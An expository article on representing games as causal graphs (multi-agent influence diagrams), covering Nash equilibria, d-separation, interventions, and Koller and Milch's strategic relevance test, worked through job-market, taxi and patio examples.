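# Causal graphs and game-theoretic equilibrium: how causal models represent agents who reason about each other's decisions

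## What are games, equilibria and causal graphs?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several agents make choices and each agent's result depends on what the others choose. An agent can be a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The two subjects developed largely separately, but since the early 2000s a fairly small literature, mostly in artificial intelligence, has represented games as graphs whose arrows show what each agent observes before choosing and what each choice affects.

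One can also write the same game as a table of payoffs or a tree of moves, and its equilibria are the same in each form. The case for using a graph therefore depends on whether it makes the equilibria easier to find, or helps with questions about change and information that a table doesn't answer.

### Games and equilibria

A game consists of a set of agents, a set of strategies for each agent, and a payoff (or utility) for each agent under every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan for what the agent will do in every situation it might face. The normal form of a game is a table in which each cell corresponds to a choice of one strategy per agent and lists the resulting payoffs.

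*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) uses a version of the game Chicken. A deterrer has threatened to retaliate against any attack, and is either ready to follow through or bluffing. An adversary cannot tell which, and either attacks or holds back. The deterrer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds back |
|---|---|---|
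| **Deterrer follows through** | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| **Deterrer bluffs** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the adversary thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the deterrer means it. Attacking then has an expected utility (the average of the payoffs, weighted by their probabilities) of 0.01 × (−1000) + 0.99 × 1 = −9.01, while holding back has one of −0.01. Holding back is therefore the adversary's best response, meaning that no other strategy has a higher expected utility against the deterrer's strategy.

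A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest. Write sᵢ for agent i's strategy, s₋ᵢ for everyone else's and EUᵢ for agent i's expected utility. The condition is that, for every agent i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ,

EUᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ EUᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

The table has two equilibria in pure strategies, where neither agent randomises. In one, the deterrer follows through and the adversary holds back; in the other, the deterrer bluffs and the adversary attacks. If the agents may randomise, there is a third, in which the deterrer follows through and the adversary attacks, each with probability 1/1000. This is an equilibrium because attacking and holding back are then both worth −0.001 to the adversary, and the deterrer likewise does equally well by following through or bluffing.

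Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many agents and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that agents may randomise. He matched each combination of strategies with the set of combinations that are best responses to it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set, which makes it an equilibrium. Nash also observed that an agent's payoff can differ between equilibria, except in two-person games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The deterrer above gets 1 in one pure equilibrium and −1 in the other, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the agents will play.

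### Trees, information and chance

A payoff table captures the order of moves and what each agent knows when it moves only implicitly, through the list of strategies. The extensive form shows both explicitly by writing the game as a tree. Each branching point belongs to an agent or to chance, each branch is an action, and the payoffs are at the ends. An information set groups the branching points that an agent cannot tell apart when it moves.

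*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a job market. Chance first makes a worker hard-working or lazy. The worker knows which and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then observes the worker's education, but not their temperament, and either offers them a job or rejects them. The system therefore has four branching points in the tree but only two information sets, "went to university" and "did not". A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from rejecting a hard one.

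Each side has two information sets with two actions at each, so it has four pure strategies, and the game tree can be written as a four-by-four table. If half of all workers are hard-working, there is one equilibrium in which nobody goes to university and the system hires everyone, and another in which everybody goes and the system hires only graduates. There is no equilibrium in which only hard workers go and the system hires only graduates, because a lazy worker would be willing to lose 2 by going to university to gain 5 from being hired.

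An agent can randomise in two ways in a game tree. A mixed strategy is a single draw, before play begins, among complete plans. A behavioural strategy is a separate draw at each information set. The difference matters only for agents who forget. For example, an agent might move left or right twice and, at the second move, no longer know what it did at the first. With a mixed strategy, it can toss a coin beforehand to choose between "left both times" and "right both times". No behavioural strategy reproduces this, because two separate draws that sometimes give left-left and sometimes right-right must also sometimes give left-right. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that for an agent with perfect recall, who never forgets what it knew or did, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Graphical models of games mostly use behavioural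 strategies, so some assumption about memory is needed to guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

### Bayesian networks and d-separation

Graphs entered this subject from probability theory. A Bayesian network has two parts. One is a directed acyclic graph, in which no trail of arrows leads back to where it started. The other is a set of conditional probabilities for each variable given its parents, the variables with arrows pointing into it. Multiplying these together yields the probability of any complete state of affairs:

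P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

This is the factorisation of the joint distribution, and it requires fewer numbers when arrows are missing. Hammond and colleagues give a four-variable example, P(c) × P(d | c) × P(b | d) × P(a | c, d). If all four variables are yes-or-no, the network needs nine numbers, while an unrestricted distribution needs fifteen.

The missing arrows also imply that some variables are irrelevant to others, given what we already know. A graphical test called d-separation finds these cases by checking for three small patterns of arrows.

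In a chain, A → B → C, A gives no further information about C once B is known. In the job market, temperament affects education and education affects the offer. Among workers with the same education, temperament does not help predict the offer, because it is not an input to the hiring system.

In a fork, A ← B → C, B is a cause of both A and C. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, and smoking itself has no effect on cancer. Smoking and cancer will be correlated in the population, but not among people who all carry the gene.

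A collider, A → B ← C, has the opposite effect, because learning B can make the independent causes A and C dependent. Suppose a car fails to start if, and only if, its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and each fault independently has a probability of 0.1. Before anyone turns the key, learning that the tank is empty doesn't change the probability that the battery is flat. The car fails to start with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, and if it does fail, the probability of a flat battery rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If someone then finds that the tank is empty, that explains the failure, and the probability of a flat battery returns to 10%. If the tank has fuel, the battery must be flat. Agents in games often observe common effects, so the same pattern arises when one agent tries to work out what another has done.

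A set of known variables blocks a path if the path has a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor anything downstream of it is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set in every distribution that factorises along the graph. If it leaves a path unblocked, the two variables are dependent given the set in at least one such distribution, but they may be independent in others because particular numbers happen to cancel out.

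### Seeing, doing and what would have happened

So far, the arrows don't have to be causal. With two variables, A → B and B → A can represent exactly the same probabilities, but the direction starts to matter once somebody intervenes.

*A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994) compares two causal accounts of smoking and lung cancer. In one, smoking causes lung cancer. In the other, which is false, a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. Either account can explain the higher cancer rate among smokers, but taking up smoking raises a person's risk of cancer only in the first.

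We can illustrate the gap with invented numbers for the gene story. Half the population has the gene. Carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2. Carriers get cancer with probability 0.2 and others with probability 0.02, whether or not they smoke. Among smokers, 80% are carriers, so the probability of cancer given smoking is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 16.4%. Among non-smokers it is 5.6%. Forcing everyone to smoke, or everyone to stop, would still leave half the population with the gene, so the cancer rate would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 11% in either case.

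The do-operator, written do(X = x), marks this second kind of probability. P(cancer | do(smoking)) is the probability of cancer among people who were made to smoke, whereas P(cancer | smoking) is the probability among people who were seen smoking. Computing the first means deleting the factor for the variable under intervention from the factorised product and fixing that variable at its new value. In the gene story, this removes P(smoking | gene), which amounts to cutting the arrow from gene to smoking. A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network for which this method gives the right answer under every such intervention. Softer interventions replace a variable's probabilities with new ones instead of forcing a single value.

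Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this theory, sorts causal questions into three levels, each of which needs stronger assumptions than the one below:

- Association: how common is lung cancer among people who smoke?
- Intervention: how common would lung cancer be if everyone smoked?
- Counterfactual: this smoker has lung cancer; would she have it if she had never smoked?

Answering the third kind of question requires a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its parents and a background variable that represents everything left out of the graph. All the randomness comes from the background variables, so their values determine the values of all the other variables.

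A bet on a fair coin, another example from Heckerman and Shachter, shows why the functions are necessary. The bettor wins with probability one half whichever side she calls. An experiment that made thousands of people call heads and thousands call tails would find no difference, and an ordinary diagram that left out the coin would need no arrow from the call to the win. Suppose she called heads and lost. Pearl's procedure takes three steps to work out whether she would have won with tails. The first step uses the evidence to update the background variables. Since she lost on heads, the coin must have landed tails. The second step is an intervention that changes her call to tails, and the third computes the result, which is a certain win. If the game were rigged so that the house ignored the call and picked winners by a separate draw, she would still have lost with tails. Yet every observed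 frequency and every experimental result would be the same in both games, so probabilities at the first two levels cannot distinguish them.

### From influence diagrams to causal games

Decision analysts were meanwhile using influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with decision variables and a utility variable added for a single decision maker. The arrows into a decision variable show what the decision maker knows when choosing. According to the *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used these diagrams in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information that the Defense Intelligence Agency collected. The region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional decision tree. Ronald Howard and James Matheson described the method in a 1981 technical report, which no journal printed until 2005, as Horvitz (2005) recounts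 in *From the Guest Editor*. Pearl, in *Influence Diagrams*, argues that because the early diagrams lacked formal foundations, they had only a mild effect on research into automated reasoning, and Bayesian networks became central to the field instead.

Decision analysts had avoided the word "cause", but Heckerman and Shachter introduced it by defining it in terms of decisions. On their account, a variable is fixed relative to a set of decisions if it would take the same value whatever the decision maker chose. The causes of a variable that is not fixed are a smallest set of other variables such that, once their values are given, the decisions make no further difference to it. Oddly, this makes causes depend on the options available. A person's genes have no causes relative to the decision whether to smoke, but they do have one if gene therapy is an option. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations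 for Causal Reasoning*, which followed a year later, defended this dependence as a gain in clarity. The definition suits decision-making, where a cause that nobody can act on is of little use, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that causes exist whether or not anybody can act on them.

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended influence diagrams to several decision makers by giving each decision and utility variable an owner, so that a diagram could represent a game. A longer journal version with the same title followed (Koller and Milch, 2003). Game trees can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, and Koller and Milch wanted to use the independences in a graph to find equilibria faster. The arrows between chance variables in their diagrams could be merely probabilistic. Hammond and colleagues required these arrows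 to be causal and called the result a causal game.

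## What does a payoff table leave out that a causal graph shows?

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) describes a game as variables connected by arrows. The job-market game is small enough to write out in full as a graph, a tree and a table, so we can check what information each form contains.

### Variables, arrows and policies

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) consists of a set of agents, a directed acyclic graph and a set of conditional probability distributions. The graph has chance variables, which take their values at random, decision variables, whose values the agents choose, and utility variables, which hold the payoffs. Every decision and utility variable belongs to one agent, and an agent may have several of each. Each chance or utility variable V has a distribution P(v | pa_V), where pa_V stands for the values of V's parents. A MAID is therefore a Bayesian network in which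 the decision variables have no distributions until the agents choose them.

An agent fills in a blank by choosing a decision rule π_D(d | pa_D), which is the probability of each action d given what the agent observes at decision D. All of one agent's decision rules together form its policy, and a policy profile π holds one policy for every agent. A policy profile completes the network and gives a joint distribution over all the variables:

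P^π(x, d, u) = ∏ P(v | pa_V) × ∏ π_D(d | pa_D).

The first product runs over the chance and utility variables and the second over the decisions. Agent i's expected utility is the sum of the expected values of its utility variables:

EUᵢ(π) = Σ_U Σ_u u × P^π(U = u), for every utility variable U that belongs to i.

The condition for a Nash equilibrium is the same as in a payoff table, with policies in place of strategies.

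An arrow's meaning depends on the kind of variable it points to. An arrow into a decision is an information edge, which means the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before choosing. An arrow into a chance or utility variable is an influence edge, which means that variable's value depends on the one at the tail. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) draws information edges as dotted lines and influence edges as solid ones.

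An arrow means that one variable may depend directly on another, not that it must. A hiring system that observes education, for example, may still treat every applicant alike. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption because it rules out direct dependence. Without an information edge from temperament to the hiring decision, the system's decision rule cannot treat hard-working and lazy graduates differently. Similarly, a degree can affect the firm's payoff only through something else, such as the offer, if there is no influence edge from education to that payoff.

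The arrows alone don't determine a game, since many sets of payoffs and probabilities fit the same graph. Hammond and colleagues (2021) therefore use "diagram" only for the graph and "model" for the graph with its numbers. Computing an equilibrium requires the numbers as well.

### The job market as a graph and as a tree

The job-market graph has five variables: the worker's temperament T, the worker's decision D¹ about university, the hiring system's decision D² about the offer, and the utilities U¹ for the worker and U² for the firm. There are two information edges, T → D¹ and D¹ → D². There are also five influence edges, from T, D¹ and D² into U¹ and from T and D² into U². The joint distribution is therefore

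P(t) × π₁(d¹ | t) × π₂(d² | d¹) × P(u¹ | t, d¹, d²) × P(u² | t, d²).

Five variables in a fixed order can have at most ten arrows between them, and this graph has seven. There is no arrow from T to D², because the system can't observe temperament. There is none from D¹ to U², because the firm wants hard workers and doesn't care about degrees as such. There is none between U¹ and U², because neither side cares directly how well the other does.

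The job-market tree has seven branching points and eight endings. The worker's payoff comes first in each pair below.

| | Offer | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard-working, university** | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| **Hard-working, no university** | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| **Lazy, university** | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| **Lazy, no university** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The tree gives the same probabilities, observations and payoffs as the graph with its numbers, but some facts about the game are harder to find in it. We can see that the firm is indifferent to degrees only by comparing its payoffs across pairs of endings that differ only in education. Hammond and colleagues also describe a variant in which the firm has a vacancy where education matters and temperament doesn't. The tree for this variant has the same shape, with different payoffs at the ends. In the graph, an arrow from D¹ to U² replaces the one from T to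 U².

Vonk and colleagues advise using a normal form for simultaneous decisions and a game tree for sequential ones. Trees can also represent incomplete information, meaning uncertainty about the game itself, although the paper claims that they can't and that a Bayesian game is necessary. In a Bayesian game, each agent has a private type, and payoffs depend on the types. The worker's temperament is such a type, and the tree represents it with an opening move by chance. This works as long as the agents agree on the probabilities of the types.

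### The job market as a table

In the four-by-four table, each cell averages the payoffs over the two temperaments, which are equally likely.

| | Hire everyone | Hire only graduates | Hire only non-graduates | Hire nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never study** | 5, 0.5 | 0, −0.5 | 5, 0.5 | 0, −0.5 |
| **Study only if hard-working** | 4.5, 0.5 | 2, 1.5 | 2, −1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| **Study only if lazy** | 4, 0.5 | 1.5, −1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | −1, −0.5 |
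| **Always study** | 3.5, 0.5 | 3.5, 0.5 | −1.5, −0.5 | −1.5, −0.5 |

For example, suppose the worker studies only if hard-working and the system hires only graduates. A hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 and a lazy one gets 0, for an average of 2. The firm gets 3 from hiring the hard worker and 0 from rejecting the lazy one, for an average of 1.5.

Readers can still infer some of the story from the labels in the margins, but those labels are not part of the normal form, which consists only of the strategies and the payoffs. If we replace the labels with numbers, the same sixteen cells could describe a game in which two agents each press one of four buttons at the same time, neither agent has a hidden temperament, and there is nothing to observe.

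The averaging also mixes probabilities with payoffs, so different markets can produce the same table. Imagine a second job market in which only a quarter of workers are hard-working. For hard workers, a job is worth 10 and university costs 2. For lazy workers, a job is worth 10/3 and university costs 4/3. The firm gains 6 from hiring a hard worker, loses 4/3 from hiring a lazy one and loses 2 from rejecting a hard one. When only hard workers study and the system hires only graduates, the worker's average is 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2 and the firm's is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, as before. The other fifteen cells also match, because each cell depends only on the products of probabilities and payoffs, which are the same in both markets.

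The two markets would differ if a quarter of workers were hard-working. In the first market, hiring everyone when nobody studies would give the firm 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.75, and rejecting everyone would give it −0.25, so it would stop hiring. In the second market, a quarter of workers are already hard-working, and the firm is willing to hire everyone. Because both markets have the same table, a reader can't work out the firm's choice from the table alone, but can from the graph or the tree with its numbers.

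### Three families of equilibria

We can find the equilibria from the decision rules. Let a be the probability that the system hires a graduate and b the probability that it hires a non-graduate. Before its cost, going to university is worth 5(a − b) to a worker. A hard worker goes if this is more than 1, and a lazy worker if it is more than 2. Now suppose a share x of some group of applicants is hard-working. Hiring from the group gives the firm 3x − 2(1 − x) per applicant and rejecting gives it −x, so the firm prefers to hire if x is above 1/3.

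If 5(a − b) is below 1, nobody goes. Half of the non-graduates are then hard-working, so the system hires every non-graduate and b = 1. There are no graduates, so a can take any value, which gives the first family of equilibria.

If 5(a − b) is exactly 1, lazy workers stay away and hard workers are indifferent. Some hard workers must go, because otherwise b would be 1 and a would have to be 1.2, which is more than the maximum of 1. All graduates are then hard-working, so a = 1 and b = 4/5. With b = 4/5, the system randomises over non-graduates, which is optimal only if exactly a third of them are hard-working. This happens when half of the hard workers go. This is the only equilibrium in the second family.

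If 5(a − b) is between 1 and 2, only hard workers go. The system would then hire every graduate and no one else, which would make 5(a − b) equal to 5. That is outside the assumed range, so there is no equilibrium in this case.

If 5(a − b) is at least 2, all hard workers go. Lazy workers would stay away only if 5(a − b) were exactly 2. But if any did, all non-graduates would be lazy and at least half of the graduates hard-working, so the system would again hire all graduates and nobody else. Then 5(a − b) would be 5, which contradicts the value of 2. Everyone must therefore go, so a = 1 and b is at most 3/5, which is the third family.

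| | Who goes to university | Chance of an offer: graduates | Chance of an offer: non-graduates | Worker's expected utility | Firm's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First family** | Nobody | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| **Second family** | Half of the hard workers | 1 | 4/5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| **Third family** | Everyone | 1 | Anything from 0 to 3/5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The firm gets the same payoff in every family of equilibria that Hammond and colleagues list, so it gains nothing in equilibrium from what a degree reveals about temperament. The worker's payoff falls as more people study.

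The table produces the same results. In the second family, the worker plays "never study" and "study only if hard-working" with equal probability, while the system plays "hire everyone" with probability 4/5 and "hire only graduates" with probability 1/5. Against the system's mixture, the two strategies the worker uses are each worth 4, and the worker's other two are each worth 3.5. Against the worker's mixture, the two strategies the system uses are each worth 0.5 to the firm, and the system's other two are each worth −0.5.

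### The case for the table

The normal form has a serious defence, which is that whatever it leaves out makes no difference to rational agents. Frederick Thompson, in *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form* (1952), described four changes to a game tree that leave the strategic situation as it was:

- swapping two moves when neither mover sees what the other did
- merging two consecutive moves by the same agent into one
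- adding a move that affects nothing
- changing whether an agent remembers its own earlier move, when it could work this out from its strategy anyway

Thompson proved that such changes can turn one tree into another exactly when the two trees have the same reduced normal form. A tree's reduced normal form is its payoff table after merging any strategies that always give every agent the same payoffs.

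Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, argued that the reduced normal form contains everything that matters for rational decisions, so a good theory of equilibrium should depend on nothing else. A strategy specifies an action for every situation an agent might face, so a fully rational agent can choose one before play begins and do just as well as if it had waited to see how the game unfolds.

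An obvious objection is that a table doesn't show the order of moves, so it can't exclude strategies that an agent would regret on reaching a particular point in the tree. Kohlberg and Mertens partly answered this by pointing out that a proper equilibrium, though defined on the table, leads to sensible choices at every information set in every tree with that table. A proper equilibrium survives when agents occasionally make mistakes, and make the mistakes that lower their payoff more much less often than those that lower it less. Not everyone accepts the wider thesis, and many equilibrium concepts still refer to the tree directly.

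If you have the correct payoff table for a fixed game, you can find all its Nash equilibria without drawing a graph. Hammond and colleagues prove that translating between a game tree and a MAID keeps the Nash equilibria the same. They match each strategy in the tree with policies in the graph that give every agent the same expected utility, ignoring what an agent would do in situations that can't arise, so no agent's incentives change.

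Kohlberg and Mertens considered agents who face one fixed game. The two job markets with the same payoff table don't refute their view, because rational agents could play both in the same way. The difference between the markets matters to someone who wants to know how behaviour would change if the game changed, such as a regulator or the designer of the hiring system.

### What the graph adds

We can read independences from a causal graph's arrows without arithmetic. For example, temperament and the offer are independent given education. Hammond and colleagues point out that this holds under any policy profile, so the probability that a hired graduate is hard-working equals the probability that any graduate is. Similarly, once we know the temperament and the offer, learning the worker's payoff doesn't help to predict the firm's. In a tree or a table, such facts are equalities between numbers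 that someone has to think of checking. Independences also help to establish which decisions an agent needs to predict, and so to break large games into smaller ones.

The graph also keeps changes to the game local, provided its arrows are causal. Changing the share of hard workers replaces only the factor P(t), and a scholarship changes only the worker's payoff function. Giving the system a reliable test of temperament adds one information edge, T → D². In the table, the first two changes can alter the payoffs in many cells. The third enlarges the table from 16 cells to 64, because the system would then have four situations to plan for and so 2⁴ = 16 strategies. In each case, we would still have to work out the new equilibria, which would depend on whether the agents knew about the change when they chose their policies.

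We can also alter a tree by replacing the probabilities at some of its branching points, but according to Hammond and colleagues, this works only for a limited set of changes. A tree puts all moves in a single order, even simultaneous ones, and a new rule for a move can depend only on moves earlier in the tree. Suppose two firms set prices simultaneously and the tree shows firm A first. We can ask what would happen if B copied A's price, but we would have to redraw the tree to ask what would happen if A copied B's. In the graph, neither price has an arrow to the other, so we can add one in either direction.

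### Translating between trees and graphs

To turn a MAID into a tree, we list its variables with parents before their children and split the tree on each variable in turn. We label each chance branch with its conditional probability. Two branching points for the same decision belong to the same information set exactly when the variables that the agent observes have the same values at both. For the job market, the order must be temperament, education, offer, which gives the tree with eight endings. When the arrows permit several orders, as they do for simultaneous moves, one graph corresponds to several trees.

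If we need the tree only to find equilibria, we can leave out any chance variable that no agent observes and average the payoffs over its possible values. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, one warehouse robot moves quickly or slowly and might break something. A second robot sees only the first robot's speed and decides whether to patrol. Leaving out the breakage reduces the tree from eight endings to four.

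Translating a game tree into a causal graph requires information that the tree doesn't contain. In the job-market tree, the worker has two branching points, one for each temperament, and the tree doesn't show that both represent the same choice about university. Whoever does the translation must therefore group the branching points that represent the same variable. The branching points in a group must have the same number of branches, no path may pass through a group twice, and every path to a group must pass through the same earlier groups. The procedure then merges each group into one variable, draws arrows to it from every variable earlier in the tree, deletes the arrows into decisions from variables that the agent doesn't observe, and gives each agent its own utility variables. Without the groups, each information set can become a separate variable, which makes the graph larger than necessary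 but still equivalent to the tree.

### Which form is smaller, and which is clumsier

A tree splits at every variable, so a game with n yes-or-no variables can have 2ⁿ endings. The graph stays small if each variable has few parents. Suppose twenty agents each make a yes-or-no choice after seeing only the previous agent's choice, and each agent's payoff depends only on those two choices. The graph has twenty decisions and twenty utilities, and 78 numbers specify all the payoffs. The tree has 2²⁰ endings, or just over a million. The payoff table has 2 × 4¹⁹ cells, or about 550 billion, because the first agent has two strategies and each of the others has four.

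The graph is smaller only because of its missing arrows. If every agent saw all the earlier choices, and every payoff depended on all twenty, each utility variable would need a number for each of the million combinations, and the graph would have almost no advantage in size. Hammond and colleagues note that a MAID never needs more space than the corresponding tree, but this assumes that the probabilities and payoffs inside each variable are themselves stored as small trees. If they are stored as ordinary tables, the graph can be larger than the tree.

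A causal graph can hide the structure of a game in which some moves are possible only after certain histories. Suppose a worker decides whether to apply for a job. If she applies, she has an interview that goes well or badly, and the firm then makes an offer or rejects her. The game tree has five endings, since the game ends at once if she doesn't apply. The causal graph has variables for the interview and the offer whether or not she applies. For the case where she doesn't, the modeller has to add a value such as "no interview" and let the firm make a decision that affects nobody. A utility table would then cover 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations of values, and the arrows would not show that the game can end early.

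Graphs are also awkward when the direction of dependence varies. If a coin toss determines which of two firms announces its price first, A's price depends on B's when B goes first, and B's depends on A's when A goes first. A tree can represent this with two branches that put the firms in different orders. A MAID can't have arrows in both directions because they would form a cycle. The modeller has to split each firm's price into two variables, one for when it moves first and one for when it moves second.

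## Whose decisions must an agent predict, and how does that help find equilibria?

In a Nash equilibrium every policy is a best response to all the others, but we often don't have to work out everyone's behaviour at once. For example, a driver who sees that the car ahead has stopped can brake without knowing the other driver's habits. Koller and Milch found a test that uses the arrows of a MAID to identify which other decisions an agent has to predict. They used it to split large games into smaller ones and solve these one after another.

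### Strategic relevance

The decision rule at one decision, D′, is strategically relevant to the rule at another, D, if changing only the rule at D′ can change which rule is best at D. Formally, some rule for D must be optimal under one policy profile but not under another that differs only at D′.

This definition needs a qualification, which a game from Hammond and colleagues illustrates. Two self-driving taxis look for passengers outside two neighbouring hotels. The first taxi chooses a hotel, and the second sees that choice before making its own. Guests at the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for the same guests. The first taxi's payoff comes first in each cell.

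| | Second taxi: expensive hotel | Second taxi: cheap hotel |
|---|---|---|
| **First taxi: expensive hotel** | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| **First taxi: cheap hotel** | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

The second taxi should go to whichever hotel the first taxi didn't choose, and it can do this without predicting anything. But suppose the first taxi always goes to the expensive hotel. Then "always go to the cheap hotel" is also an optimal rule for the second taxi, because the case where it does badly never arises. That rule would stop being optimal if the first taxi switched hotels, so the definition would count the first taxi's rule as relevant. Later versions of the definition avoid this by disregarding bad choices in situations with probability zero.

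With that qualification, the first taxi's rule is irrelevant to the second taxi. The second taxi's rule is relevant to the first, because if the second always goes to one hotel, the first should choose the other.

### The graphical test

Applying the definition directly would mean comparing policy profiles under every possible set of probabilities and payoffs. Koller and Milch's test, which they call s-reachability, needs only the graph. To find out whether the rule at D′ matters for the choice at D:

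1. Find the utility variables that belong to D's owner and lie downstream of D. The owner can ignore its other payoffs here, because D doesn't affect them.
2. Add a new parent Π′ to D′, which stands for the decision rule at D′.
3. Treat D, and everything the owner observes at D, as known.
4. Look for an unblocked path from Π′ to any of the utility variables from step 1.

If there is such a path, D′ is s-reachable from D. The usual rules of d-separation determine whether a path is blocked. The extra parent works because changing the rule at D′ then means changing the value of Π′. d-separation determines whether that change could alter the probabilities of the owner's payoffs, given what the owner knows.

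Koller and Milch proved that if the test finds no path, the rule at D′ is irrelevant to D whatever the probabilities and payoffs. If it does find a path, the rule is relevant for at least one set of probabilities and payoffs on that graph, but perhaps not for the ones in the game at hand. No test that uses only the graph could do better, because relevance can also depend on the payoffs. For example, a firm that profits from every worker it hires should hire everyone, whatever the workers do, but the test would still classify the workers' decisions as ones the firm has to predict.

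The test is also fast. Checking all the other decisions against one decision takes time proportional to the number of variables, and checking every pair takes time proportional to the square of that number.

### Relevance in the job market

In the job-market game, the hiring system sees the worker's education (D¹) but not their temperament (T) when it decides on an offer (D²). To test whether the system has to predict the worker, we add a parent Π₁ to D¹. The firm's payoff is U², and the system knows D¹ and D². The path to check is

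Π₁ → D¹ ← T → U².

D¹ is a collider on this path, and it is open because the system observes education. T is the middle of a fork, which is open because the system doesn't observe temperament. The worker's rule is therefore relevant to the firm.

The system sees whether a worker went to university, but it needs the worker's decision rule to infer anything about temperament from that. If only hard workers go, the system should hire graduates, and if only lazy workers go, it should reject them.

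The worker also has to predict the system. If we add a parent Π₂ to D², the path Π₂ → D² → U¹ is unblocked because the worker chooses before the offer, without knowing D². Each side's decision rule is relevant to the other's, so we can't solve for either rule first.

If the firm cares about education instead of temperament, U² has an arrow from D¹ but not from T, and the hiring system no longer has to predict the worker. The path Π₁ → D¹ → U² is blocked because it is a chain whose middle variable is known. Observing D¹ still opens the connection between Π₁ and T, but T now leads only to the worker's payoff U¹, an unobserved collider that blocks every path from there to U².

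We can therefore solve the firm's decision first. Suppose the firm gains 3 from hiring a graduate, loses 2 from hiring a non-graduate, and gets 0 from rejecting anyone. It should hire all graduates and nobody else. A worker who goes to university then gets a job worth 5, and university costs only 1 or 2, so everyone goes. Solving this game takes two steps, whereas in the original we had to search through several cases for rules that fit together.

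### Relevance graphs

A relevance graph has one node for each decision and an arrow from D′ to D if the rule at D′ is relevant to D. (Koller and Milch draw the arrows the other way.) They compare five small games between two agents, A and B:

| Game | Must A predict B? | Must B predict A? |
|---|---|---|
| B sees A's move, and both moves affect both payoffs | Yes | No |
| B sees only a chance result of A's move, and A's move affects B's payoff only through that result | Yes | No |
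| A and B move simultaneously, and both moves affect both payoffs | Yes | Yes |
| A and B move simultaneously, and B's move doesn't affect A's payoff | No | Yes |
| A sees a card and bets, B sees the bet but not the card, and the card and both bets affect both payoffs | Yes | Yes |

The order of moves is therefore a poor guide to who has to predict whom. In the card game, B moves second and sees exactly what A did, but still needs to know A's rule, for the same reason the hiring system does. In the fourth game, the agents move simultaneously, but we can solve A's decision without considering B.

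One of Koller and Milch's examples has a longer chain of relevance. Alice is thinking of building a patio, which would be worth more to her if her neighbour Bob's tree didn't block her view of the sea. She can poison the tree. Bob can't tell whether she has, but he sees whether the tree looks sick and can pay for a tree doctor, who makes it less likely to die. Alice then sees whether the doctor came, but not how healthy the tree is, and decides whether to build.

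Bob doesn't have to predict Alice, because once he knows whether the tree is sick, it makes no difference to him how it got sick. When Alice decides about the patio, she has to know Bob's rule, because a doctor's visit is evidence about the tree only if she knows when Bob would call the doctor. When she decides about the poison, she needs both Bob's rule and her own later rule for the patio. We can therefore solve the game in the order doctor, patio, poison, optimising one decision at a time.

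This resembles backward induction, the standard method for games in which every agent sees all previous moves. Backward induction works from the last move to the first, so that whoever moves earlier can take later choices as given. It would not apply directly here, since Bob doesn't see the poisoning and Alice doesn't see the tree's health. Relevance still gives an order for solving the decisions, but it isn't the reverse of the order of play, because Bob's decision is both made and solved before Alice's decision about the patio.

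### Solving a game piece by piece

When the relevance graph has cycles, we can't always optimise one decision at a time, but we may be able to solve one group at a time. A strongly connected component is a group of decisions in which we can get from any member to any other by following arrows. If we make each component as large as possible and shrink it to a single node, the resulting graph never has a cycle, so there is always an order in which to take the components. Koller and Milch's algorithm does this as follows:

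1. Give every decision an arbitrary rule under which each action has a positive probability.
2. Choose an unsolved component that depends only on components already solved.
3. Treat all decisions outside it as chance variables that follow their current rules. Convert what remains into a game tree, find an equilibrium of it, and keep the resulting rules.
4. Repeat until every component has a solution.

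The arbitrary rules in step 1 do no harm, because the decisions that still have them are irrelevant to the component being solved. Positive probabilities ensure that those decisions can lead to every situation they allow, so the solver accounts for all of them.

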